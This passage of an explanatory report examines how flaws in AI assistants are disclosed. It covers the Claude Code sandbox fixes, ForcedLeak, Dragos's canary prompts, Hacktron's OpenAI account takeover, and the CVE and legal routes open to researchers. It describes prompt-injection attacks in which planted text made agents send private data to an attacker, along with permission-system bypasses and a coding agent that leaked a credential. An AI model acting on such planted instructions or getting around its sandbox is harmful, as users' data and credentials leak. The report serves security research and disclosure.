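Guan has also documented two quiet fixes to the version of Claude Code that programmers install on their own computers. Both concerned the sandbox that limits which sites the agent's commands can contact.

In the first case, setting the sandbox to block all outside traffic instead allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code on 26 November 2025. It issued a CVE, but only for sandbox-runtime, the component that contained the mistake. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits another researcher, bendrucker, though Guan had reported the flaw too. When Guan asked for a CVE for Claude Code itself, Anthropic replied that "the root cause is in the library" (Lyons, *Even Claude agrees*, 2026). That was accurate, but few users knew the component's name, and a scanner would warn them only if it detected the component inside Claude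 Code.

The second case was the report that Anthropic marked as a duplicate in April 2026. The flaw affected users who had allowed every address under a domain, such as all of Google's. A disguised address could pass the check and connect to an attacker's server. Guan says these users had no effective network boundary for five and a half months and should assume data may have leaked. He accepts that Anthropic fixed the flaw before he reported it. He considers a CVE optional but says an advisory "is a must".

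It is unclear which version fixed the flaw. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it shipped the fix in version 2.1.88, while Guan says the flaw lasted until 2.1.90. An advisory would have had to name the first safe version.

Anthropic publishes advisories for other flaws in Claude Code, including sandbox flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes one that received a CVE in February 2026, and ToolsLib's *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861* describes another. So Anthropic already had a way to warn users but did not use it consistently.

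### Whether the reasons for silence hold up

None of the three vendors answered Lyons when she asked about Guan's findings in April. Their reasons have to be inferred from what they told Guan and from Anthropic's later statements.

The case for not telling users is strongest for a hosted service such as Copilot Agent, because its users have no old version to replace. Press reports applied Guan's complaint about pinned versions to all three products, but it does not fit Copilot Agent.

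Even so, GitHub was still "exploring ways to further restrict" the exposure when it paid Guan. Customers who knew about it could have checked an issue for hidden text before assigning it to Copilot. They could also have searched old issues and replaced any credentials that might have leaked. A direct message to customers who had assigned such issues might have been more useful than a CVE.

For software that users install, the arguments are weaker:

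- **The risk is documented.** Anthropic can fairly say that it warned people not to use Claude Code Security Review on untrusted pull requests. This helps someone who is installing the program, but it does not tell existing users that a researcher has stolen keys this way or that the code has changed.
- **Prompt injection does not fit the usual system.** The Next Web suggests that vendors hesitate because such flaws come from model behaviour and have only partial remedies. Google's April advisory names prompt injection as a route of attack and still lists the repaired versions. A vendor can also say that a repair is partial.
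- **The fix is public.** Anthropic told Lyons that "anyone can view" the code change for the second sandbox flaw. Few users follow changes to a component they have never heard of, whereas an attacker looking for flaws might well read them.
- **Staff found the flaw first.** This is a reason not to pay a bounty. The users faced the same risk whoever found it.

The number of flaws is a better reason not to alert users to each one. RyotaK alone says he has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, and customers who received a separate alert for each might stop reading them. Most wouldn't need to do anything, because Claude Code normally updates itself. Anthropic could group minor flaws in a monthly notice and send separate alerts for serious ones. Its notices can also be short. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026), which covers a February flaw, has two sentences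 of advice: users with automatic updates already have the fix, and everyone else should update.

A vendor may also reasonably wait to publish an advisory until automatic updates have reached most users, since it can help attackers find those still running the old version. That might justify a delay of days or weeks, but Anthropic had paid Guan five months before he published.

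## What exfiltration evidence proves, and how far a demonstration may go

Before Anthropic paid Guan, it asked him to show that his technique could steal credentials. Researchers answer such requests with screenshots, recordings and server logs, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. Collecting stronger evidence can bring researchers closer to other people's data, so they have to decide how much proof a report needs and when to stop.

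### Four grades of evidence

| Evidence | What it proves | What doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of odd behaviour | The product displayed this text once | The model may have invented the data, and perhaps nothing left the account |
| Request in a server log | Something contacted the researcher's server | An automatic scanner may have made the request, which may contain nothing private |
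| Unique marker in the log | Private data reached an outside server | The cause may be unclear, and the leak may be rare |
| Repeated trial with a success rate | The leak happens about this often under these conditions | The rate may differ for other wordings, accounts and versions |

A transcript is weak evidence of a leak because models can invent convincing secrets, as requilence discovered after publicly warning of a leak. A transcript may be the best available evidence of other flaws. For example, when a stranger's document plants a false memory, nothing leaves the account, so there is no log to collect.

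A request in a log is easy to misread because many programs open links automatically. Chat apps do it to build previews, and mail filters do it to look for malware. The researcher's own browser may also have opened the link during a test. The time and network address of the request help rule out some of these explanations.

A unique marker removes most of this doubt if it exists only in the private data. If the researcher writes the marker into the malicious web page, its arrival shows only that the assistant copied text from the page, which the attacker already knew, into a web address.

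Researchers could fake any of these records, so a triager should repeat the test with a marker that the researcher has never seen.

### Seven leaks in twenty runs

Suppose a researcher, Maya, is testing an assistant that can read a user's calendar. She opens a test account and fills it with made-up appointments, one of which contains the random string `c81f0a6e2d`. She then asks the assistant, in 20 separate conversations, to summarise a web page containing planted text. In seven of them, the string arrives at her server a few seconds after the answer. The server records the first arrival at 14:03:22 UTC, which matches her recording.

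A triager who trusts the log can conclude that private data left the account seven times. There are about a trillion strings of that length and type, so coincidence is implausible. To test whether the planted text was responsible, Maya removes it from the page and runs the test another 20 times, and the string never arrives. If the planted text made no difference, a split as uneven as seven to none would occur less than 1% of the time.

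The observed success rate is 35%, but 20 runs give only a rough estimate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates the likely range from the observed rate *p*, the number of runs *n* and a constant *z*, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.35 and n = 20, this gives 0.374 ± 0.193, or about 18% to 57%. An attacker who can retry has a good chance of succeeding at any rate in that range. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

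| Attempts | If the true rate is 18% | If it is 35% | If it is 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 45% | 73% | 92% |
| 10 | 86% | 99% | Over 99% |

Ten attempts may be only ten emails to the same person. They may not be fully independent, since a filter that recognises the wording once will probably recognise it again. That would make retrying less useful than the table suggests, though an attacker can avoid this by changing the wording or writing to different people.

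The same arithmetic shows how a triager can miss a real leak. At a true rate of 35%, three attempts would produce no leak 27% of the time. At 18%, they would produce none more than half the time. A triager who wanted a 95% chance of seeing a leak at the lower rate would need about 15 attempts, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate.

Maya's attack may still meet the rule in OpenAI's safety bounty that an attack must work at least half the time, even though it succeeded in fewer than half of her runs. The interval includes 50%, and an attack that worked half the time would produce seven or fewer leaks in 20 runs about 13% of the time. A reviewer applying the rule strictly should ask for more runs before rejecting the report.

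Maya also needs to say how she chose the wording. If she tried 50 wordings and reported the best one's score, luck probably inflated the result. She can correct for this by choosing one wording first, then running 20 new tests and counting every run. Her report should also give the model version and settings.

### ForcedLeak and the five-dollar domain

Some flaws need fewer repetitions, such as ForcedLeak, which Noma Security demonstrated using an expired Salesforce domain. The flaw let an outsider obtain a company's sales leads through Agentforce, an AI agent in Salesforce's customer management software. It had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

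Companies can put a Salesforce form on their websites for potential customers to fill in. Noma wrote instructions into the form, and an AI agent read them when an employee later asked it to process the submission. Noma first planted a harmless question unrelated to sales (Dataconomy, 2025). The agent's answer showed that it would follow a stranger's instructions, but not that any data could get out.

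The expired domain, my-salesforce-cms.com, was still on Salesforce's list of trusted sites. Registering it again cost $5, according to BeyondMachines. Noma bought the domain, then planted a second instruction that made the agent send leads' names and email addresses to it. According to The Hacker News (2025), the data was sent in an image request. It then appeared in Noma's server logs.

The log was convincing because it contained lead data and came from a domain that Salesforce trusted. A high success rate would have added little to the evidence about the domain, because Salesforce could check for itself whether the domain was on its trusted list. A repeated trial would have been useful, however, for measuring how often the agent followed the planted text.

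Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had fixed it by 8 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Hackread also passes on advice that customers audit their existing leads for unusual submissions, which was sensible because Noma's log could record only what had reached Noma.

Registering the domain was protective because nobody else could buy it while Noma held it, but Noma would also receive anything that other customers' systems might still send there. A researcher who takes over a trusted address should therefore record only requests containing the test marker and discard the rest.

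### Two million canaries

Noma used a log to confirm a weakness it had already found, whereas HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, used logs to look for unnoticed thefts. From July to November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services and waited to see whether anyone would use the secrets. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three providers.

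The experiment concerned companies that most users never deal with directly. An app may send its requests through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes them to one of many inference providers (the companies that run the models). Every company along the route can read the whole prompt. Customers can ask for Zero Data Retention, under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them.

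Moore's secrets were canary tokens, which are unique fake secrets or web addresses that reveal when someone uses or opens them. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists keys to Amazon's cloud service AWS, passwords, web addresses and references to private code repositories. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so any use of it pointed to that prompt. The AWS keys opened real but empty accounts, where Amazon's logs recorded what an intruder did.

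Dragos also had to find out which companies had handled each prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes two techniques. Prompts included the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. Dragos also sent slightly malformed requests, because each router along the way wrapped the resulting error in its own message. It traced about 2,000 routes this way, but several hundred included a system it could not identify, which would make it harder to tell which company had leaked a secret.

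The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Thieves took every request Dragos sent in those windows. They tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users. The stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the thieves were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies cautions that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause.

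The clustering of the stolen keys also counts against the possibility that Dragos had lost its own list of secrets, because a thief with the whole list would have had no reason to use only the keys sent to one provider in those windows. Dragos also concluded that one attacker appeared to have breached two providers, because someone used secrets from both together on a single rented server. That inference is less secure, since a criminal who had bought the data from two different thieves could have done the same.

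In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for Zero Data Retention. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

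Other leaks required no break-in. On an open marketplace for AI services, sellers attracted traffic with low prices and switched on logging to collect the prompts. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. Dragos also found a router whose operator was sending some traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator told Dragos it had stopped.

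The three breaches are a minimum, because a canary reveals a thief only if the thief uses it. Someone who copied prompts for the business secrets in them and ignored the keys would have left no sign. The results also cannot show what share of all providers lose data, since Dragos did not choose its providers at random.

### What an opened link proves

A canary AWS key can provide stronger evidence than a canary link. A security tool might test whether a leaked key works, but it would have no reason to add new users to the account. An opened link has more innocent explanations. The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Dragos recorded large American providers returning to fetch addresses after a request.

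An unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. These included about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, six devices in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

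KBY Technologies takes this to mean that the full prompt was stored, but storing the link alone would have been enough. The distinction matters because the Chinese company MiniMax says it recorded only links and network addresses. In a notice published on 24 November in response to OpenRouter's announcement, MiniMax said its security monitor had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It also said it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had gone to third parties.

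Dragos did not name the lab, so the two accounts may not describe the same events. But MiniMax's explanation shows how a link could be kept without the rest of the prompt. MiniMax acknowledged that the affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as Zero Data Retention, so even by its own account the monitor ignored privacy settings. A private link can itself be a secret if anyone who has it can open the document. Dragos could test whether a provider keeps whole prompts by planting a phrase that no link scanner would extract and asking the provider to search for it, though the test would depend on an honest answer.

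### The providers' replies

None of the three breached providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them. Together AI's later account strongly supports the canary method. On 21 November, the company disclosed that an intruder had downloaded samples of customers' prompts, including five decoy credentials that researchers had planted. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent had put a credential in a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private store of prompts that Together AI had collected for testing, mainly on four days in June and July.

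The decoys could show that someone had read the prompts, but Together AI needed its own records to find out how. The cause was also quite different from the one Dragos suspected in the October breach, where prompts might have been copied as they entered a provider's systems. A vendor that receives a canary report therefore has good reason to investigate before accepting the researcher's theory of the cause, and it can warn customers in the meantime.

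OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. OpenRouter also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models), in some cases as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method for regular checks.

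OpenRouter accepted the findings more readily than many vendors had in earlier disputes, perhaps because the findings concerned its suppliers. But it had not named the three providers by 1 December, and Dragos did not name the three it found breached. OpenRouter could warn its own customers, but people who bought directly from the same providers had to rely on those providers to tell them. OpenRouter linked to notices from Together AI, Novita and Phala, and said that not all affected providers had published one. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

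Dragos exposed only fake secrets of its own, but such an experiment raises another ethical problem. Researchers can learn more about a theft by watching it for longer before they warn the provider, but the provider's real customers keep losing data in the meantime. A team planning a similar test should decide beforehand how soon it will warn a provider after the first canary goes off. It can keep collecting evidence from the fake accounts after the warning.

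### Test accounts and employees' accounts

For most flaws in AI assistants, a researcher can stage the whole attack with invented data, using one account as the victim and another account or a server as the attacker. Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstration sent conversations to his own server, and PromptArmor built a mock bank. A log from such a test proves the leak just as well as one containing real users' data.

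Researchers at the security company Hacktron went further on 25 July 2026. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, describes how they took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the company's internal code. They began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on Discourse software. A flaw in an image-reading component gave them control of the forum, and a separate flaw in OpenAI's login system let them get from there into the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in.

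| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron gains control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | It confirms that the problem affects other products and reports it through Bugcrowd |
| 13:30–15:30 | It enters employees' accounts, proposes a harmless code change and stops testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the flaw |

To prove its access to OpenAI's internal code without reading anything sensitive, Hacktron opened a pull request through an employee's account with the coding agent Codex. This was a good choice of proof because OpenAI could find the pull request in its own records and Hacktron did not need to copy any source code.

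Entering the employees' accounts is harder to defend. Hacktron had already sent its report and says it had confirmed that the problem went beyond the forum. It could have demonstrated the login flaw by taking over one of its own ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI knew which employees had connected Codex to its code, so its engineers could have worked out that an attacker could reach the code through those employees' accounts. If they doubted this, they could have provided a test account or asked a willing employee to take part.

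Hacktron's best argument is urgency. Any user who logged in to the forum could have lost control of an account connected to email, Slack or private code. The report arrived on a Saturday, and a demonstration inside OpenAI was likely to get attention. But Hacktron also contacted friends at OpenAI, and that may have been enough. OpenAI fixed the flaw about seven hours after the demonstration ended and 14 hours after the first report, but the timing does not show what prompted the quick response.

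Access to a real account can also expose more than the researcher intends. An employee's recent conversations may appear as soon as the page opens, and a pull request can trigger automated programs, as it did in Guan's attacks. Hacktron limited these risks by making a harmless change and then stopping, but it could not have known everything that would appear on the screen.

On 1 September OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. It said the reward was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, and that its rules explicitly excluded testing the forum, which Discourse hosts. The payment therefore did not mean that OpenAI approved of every step Hacktron took.

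A researcher can sensibly stop at the first result that settles the point in dispute. If the vendor doubts that data can leave its system, extracting one invented record is enough. If it doubts that the attack is reliable, the researcher can repeat the attack in a test account, since taking other people's data would not help show reliability. OX Security's commands on live platforms are easier to justify as a check on whether the platforms were vulnerable than as a way to show what an attacker could have stolen. If part of a test requires real accounts, the researcher can ask the vendor to run that part.

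### Collecting, keeping and publishing less

Researchers sometimes receive real data despite these precautions. They then have to choose between deleting it to protect privacy and keeping it as proof. Invented data avoids this conflict, because a researcher can keep a log of made-up appointments for years without harming anyone.

A researcher who obtains real data can note the time, the kind of information and the number of records, then tell the vendor immediately and agree on how to delete the copies. Copies may be in server backups, screen recordings and conversations with an AI tool that helped analyse the log. The researcher should not ask for money in exchange for deletion. HackerOne excludes research conducted for extortion from its standard safe harbour.

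A published log needs much less detail than a private report. Readers may need the time of a request and enough of a marker to match it to the test, but they don't need the user's network address, session keys or message. It is safer to remove sensitive text before taking a screenshot than to encode or blur it, because anyone can decode encoded text and blurred text is sometimes recoverable. If a real password appeared in the log, its owner must replace it even if the published version hides it.

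Hacktron removed the link to its pull request at OpenAI's request, but readers lost little because they could not have opened it anyway. Dragos took a more ingenious approach and gave a provider only eight characters of a link. These were enough for the provider to look for the record, and withholding the rest created a further test of what someone had stored.

### Safe harbour for AI research in 2026

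Whether a demonstration is legal often depends on whether the computer's owner authorised it. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law, as CyberScoop recounts. That reduces the risk of federal prosecution, but it doesn't prevent a company from suing or bind prosecutors elsewhere. Britain separately criminalises unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small Indian firm, so a weekend's work can involve the laws of at least two countries.

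Companies can reduce this uncertainty with a safe harbour. IBM (2025) promises one for work done solely to test or investigate a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, if researchers use what they learn mainly to improve security. A demonstration on a test account easily meets these conditions, but one on an employee's account meets them less clearly, because even a well-intentioned researcher may cause harm by reading private messages.

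Such promises have been harder to apply to AI research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. The division between security and "model safety" adds to the problem. If a safe harbour covers only work within a bounty's scope, a researcher may not know whether it applied until the vendor classifies the report as one or the other.

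On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour specifically for good-faith AI research. Organisations can use it to authorise testing of their AI systems and promise researchers legal protection. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety research and the study of unintended behaviour, so a "model safety" label should matter less where a company has adopted it. But adoption is voluntary, and authorising testing does not commit a company to accept a report or fix the flaw.

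Privacy law is another reason for both sides to prefer invented data. HackerOne warns that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach. A researcher who opens a real customer's file may therefore leave the vendor unsure whether it must notify the authorities. HackerOne suggests that clear authorisation may help distinguish research from a breach, but a test with no real data avoids the problem.

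Products that combine several companies' services also pose a problem because each company can authorise testing only of its own systems. OpenAI could not give Hacktron permission to break into Discourse's servers. Hacktron used the forum flaw before reporting it to Discourse through Discourse's bounty programme. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they begin, and a system hosted by another company is a clear reason to ask.

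GitHub has dealt with part of this problem by promising not to take legal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. If a report also affects another company, GitHub may pass on details that do not identify the researcher, but only after it has told the researcher and the other company has committed not to pursue legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. These terms cannot protect a researcher from legal action by a company that discovers the testing in its own logs.

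## Where a researcher can turn after a refusal

A vendor can refuse a report even when the evidence is good. The researcher can then appeal to the bounty platform, write to the vendor's security staff, bring in a coordinator, request a CVE, complain to a regulator, talk to a journalist or publish. Each step tends to be more public than the one before. Only a regulator can order the vendor to fix the flaw, and only where a law covers the product.

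| Route | What the researcher submits | What the recipient can compel | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The closed report and new evidence | A second review by its own triagers | The vendor ignores the platform too |
| Vendor's security staff | A short summary and the report number | A fix, if they agree | They send the researcher back to the platform |
| Coordinator | A full report and the history of contact | Nothing, but it can publish | It declines the case |
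| CVE authority | The product and the type of flaw | A public record of the flaw | It agrees with the vendor |
| Regulator | A complaint or incident report | Correction or a fine | The flaw falls outside the law |
| Journalist | Evidence, dates and the vendor's replies | Nothing | The vendor doesn't comment |
| The public | The findings | Nothing | The vendor stands by its decision |

### Appeals to the platform and the vendor

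An appeal is most likely to work if it addresses the reason the report was closed, since a second reviewer who sees the same evidence has little reason to decide differently. GitHub reopened Guan's report on Copilot after he showed which protection had failed.

A platform can overrule its own triagers, as HackerOne did in Mindgard's dispute with Cursor. But the vendor is the platform's customer, and the platform cannot order it to fix the flaw or even to reply.

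Writing to a named member of the vendor's security staff can help when a triager has made a mistake or, as Mindgard found with Cursor, when nobody answers the vendor's mailbox. But some vendors, such as Notion, refuse to review closed reports outside the bounty platform.

The researcher should ask whether the vendor denies that the flaw exists or accepts that it does but has decided not to fix it. The answer affects what the researcher can do later, especially when requesting a CVE.

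### How CERT/CC takes a case

CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's software through an online platform called VINCE. In guidance dating from at least May 2024, CERT/CC promises a response within three days and lists what it considers when deciding whether to coordinate a case:

- The vendor has not replied, or has stopped replying, for about two weeks.
- The vendor has fixed a critical flaw without clearly documenting the fix.
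- The flaw affects several vendors.
- The flaw could cause damage on a national or global scale.
- The reporter wants to remain anonymous.

Several of the disputes over AI tools would have qualified for CERT/CC's help. Cursor was silent for months, Anthropic changed Claude Code Security Review without an advisory, and OX Security's findings about MCP involved many companies. But the list does not mention a vendor that promptly says no, so Rehberger, whose Claude report Anthropic closed within an hour, would have had a weaker case.

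CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says the center's analysts try to verify a report before accepting it. They then contact the vendor and open a discussion that everyone in the case can read. Vendors who join later can see the earlier posts, so the researcher should leave out anything those vendors don't need to know.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a standard, as a change to MCP would have. If the vendor disagrees, CERT/CC also posts the vendor's statement, so readers get both views from an organisation that, unlike Mindgard or PromptArmor, isn't advertising a security product. But it may decline a case, or decide not to publish, if the flaw is minor or CERT/CC has little to add.

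CERT/CC has handled AI cases. *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes flaws that Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy found in The Librarian, an assistant that manages users' mail and documents. CERT/CC notified the maker on 6 November 2025 and published 71 days later. The maker fixed the flaws and retired the affected tools.

Four of the flaws involved the tool that fetched web pages, which could expose the company's internal systems, and each received a CVE. Two others let a user extract the system prompt, the maker's standing instructions to the model. CERT/CC described these two in its note, but they received no CVE. The maker had argued that "prompt content is not a secrecy boundary in our threat model". CERT/CC does not say whether this argument influenced its decision, but the result resembles the distinction many vendors make between infrastructure and model output.

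A flaw that involves prompt injection can still appear in CERT/CC's vulnerability notes. *CERT Recently Published Vulnerability Notes* includes one in MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, that allowed planted text to make an agent run commands on the computer. MS-Agent had a list of forbidden commands, but an attacker could get around it. This case doesn't show how CERT/CC deals with a vendor that insists its product is working as intended.

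### FLARE-AI

A researcher whose finding affects several companies may have to fill in a separate form for each. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organisations. Six of the twelve are listed below, along with FLARE-AI, the system Longpre's team built in response.

| System | Products covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
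|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The researchers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

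FLARE-AI's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow.

Reporters can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the server. They can also send it to any of dozens of developers, databases and coordinators, which the system suggests based on the product and the type of flaw. The report is machine-readable, and the system can convert it into the format CERT/CC uses.

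After a vendor refuses a report, the researcher can send the same report to a coordinator and other affected developers. None of them has to act on it, and the original vendor can reject it again for the same reason. Each additional recipient also increases the risk that details of the flaw will leak before it is fixed.

There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI improves reporting. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out unclear terms and a missing "unknown" option, which the designers corrected. But Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether people report more flaws or recipients review them faster. They could test the second by giving reviewers reports of the same flaws on FLARE-AI's form and on vendors' own forms, then comparing how many flaws the reviewers can reproduce.

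The designers admit several other weaknesses. They consulted mostly North American and European organisations. Some recipients will need more information than one form can reasonably collect, and small developers may lack the resources to process machine-readable reports. Collecting details of unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is one reason the system does not store reports centrally. Security researchers also warned that many near-identical reports could flood the system. Because FLARE-AI makes it easy to send each report to many recipients, this is a serious concern when triage teams are already overloaded.

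### Who can assign a CVE

A CVE gives customers and their security scanners a record of the flaw, though it does not oblige the vendor to fix it. The organisations that may issue CVEs are called numbering authorities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority whose scope best fits the product has the right of first refusal. That authority is often the vendor. OpenAI is the authority for its own products. Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026).

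If the vendor is not a CVE Numbering Authority, a researcher can apply for a CVE identifier from MITRE, a non-profit that acts as an authority of last resort. The applicant names the affected product, categorises the flaw and states a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. MITRE does not negotiate with the vendor for the researcher, and it publishes a CVE record only after the flaw is public.

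When a vendor that has its own numbering authority declines a researcher's request, the researcher's next step depends on whether the flaw is public and on what the vendor admits. A "root" is an organisation that supervises numbering authorities.

| Is the flaw public? | Vendor's answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It refuses to assign a CVE or is silent for 72 hours | A root decides whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, directs another authority to assign a CVE |
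| No | It accepts that there is a vulnerability but won't assign a CVE | The last-resort authority can assign one without a dispute |
| No | It says there is no vulnerability | The researcher must open a dispute |

A researcher can get a CVE more easily when the vendor writes "this is real, but we accept the risk" than when it writes "this is not a vulnerability". HackerOne's "Informative" label doesn't show which of these the vendor means, so the researcher needs the vendor's position in writing.

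In January 2026, members of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, clarified that the widely cited 72-hour limit for assigning a CVE starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. The limit therefore does not speed up that determination, which is what researchers and vendors usually disagree about.

### How disputes end

The curl maintainers' post *a CVE dispute* describes a reporter's appeal to MITRE. In December 2025, curl, an open-source project, fixed a bug in how it checked websites' security certificates. It decided not to issue a CVE because an attack required several very unlikely conditions. After the reporter appealed, MITRE contacted curl on 10 February, 28 May and 15 June 2026 and received much the same explanation each time. On 24 June MITRE ruled in curl's favour, and its decision was final.

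Curl's argument was reasonable, because its software runs in about 30 billion installations, by its own estimate, and each CVE creates work for security teams around the world. But a researcher reporting an urgent flaw could not wait four and a half months for a decision. MITRE gives disputed cases no priority over other requests, and says AI has made 2026 a difficult year for everyone who handles vulnerability data. MITRE also cannot intervene if the vendor's authority belongs to the separate hierarchy that CISA supervises.

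A researcher won a different dispute, which the CVE Board discussed without naming the parties. The vendor initially said the report did not describe a vulnerability, but another numbering authority took up the researcher's case and eventually published the CVE itself. An ally with the power to issue CVEs can help, though the minutes don't record what changed the outcome.

Vendors can also challenge a CVE that someone else has published. While the disagreement lasts, the record can carry a "disputed" tag and must include an explanation. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, the tag can be temporary or indefinite. A numbering authority can instead withdraw a record by changing its status to "rejected", for example after concluding that no vulnerability exists.

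Some CVE Board members have suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision on permanent disputes, while others saw more value in showing users both sides. For a researcher, a disputed record is much better than no record, because customers can still find the flaw and judge the vendor's objection.

### How the CVE rules apply to AI and hosted services

The current CVE Program rules took effect on 25 August 2026. They forbid numbering authorities from basing a CVE decision solely on whether a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If every affected product exists only as a hosted service, the CVE record must carry a tag indicating this.

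This does not mean OpenAI must assign a CVE to every leak in ChatGPT. Authorities should disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE if it could cause significant harm or requires customers to act or assess their risk. OpenAI could argue that a leak it has already fixed on its own servers meets neither condition, but that argument would be weak if the leaked conversations might have contained passwords, which customers would need to change.

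Other rules bear directly on earlier disputes:

- **Default settings.** Authorities should treat a default as a vulnerability if it produces surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. Claude's "package managers only" setting, which allowed uploads to a stranger's account, seems to qualify. A default that is consistently well documented and widely known need not count.
- **Filters.** Getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability. New wording that slips past a prompt injection filter would therefore rarely earn a CVE, but a specific mistake in the filter's code might.
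- **Shared specifications.** If developers can use a specification securely, each vulnerable product gets its own CVE. If they cannot, the specification gets a single CVE. The separate CVEs for LangFlow and other products fit Anthropic's view that developers can use MCP safely.

The August version also added a rule that an authority must offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict the steps needed to assign and publish it. An authority that fails to do so loses its right of first refusal. A vendor that takes requests only through a confidential bounty programme may therefore have to open another channel.

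AI companies are also gaining a role in the CVE Program as finders of flaws. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for companies whose models may discover vulnerabilities faster than existing procedures can handle. The pilot supplements the ordinary rules, so those rules still apply when someone reports a flaw in these companies' own products.

### What the law requires of a vendor

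The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating these disputes, but its main duties are not yet in force. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send them a fuller notice within 72 hours, and inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents.

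Even a perfect proof of concept from a researcher does not trigger these reporting duties. The Act defines active exploitation as use by a malicious actor without the system owner's permission, and Rehberger's tests on his own account were neither malicious nor unauthorised.

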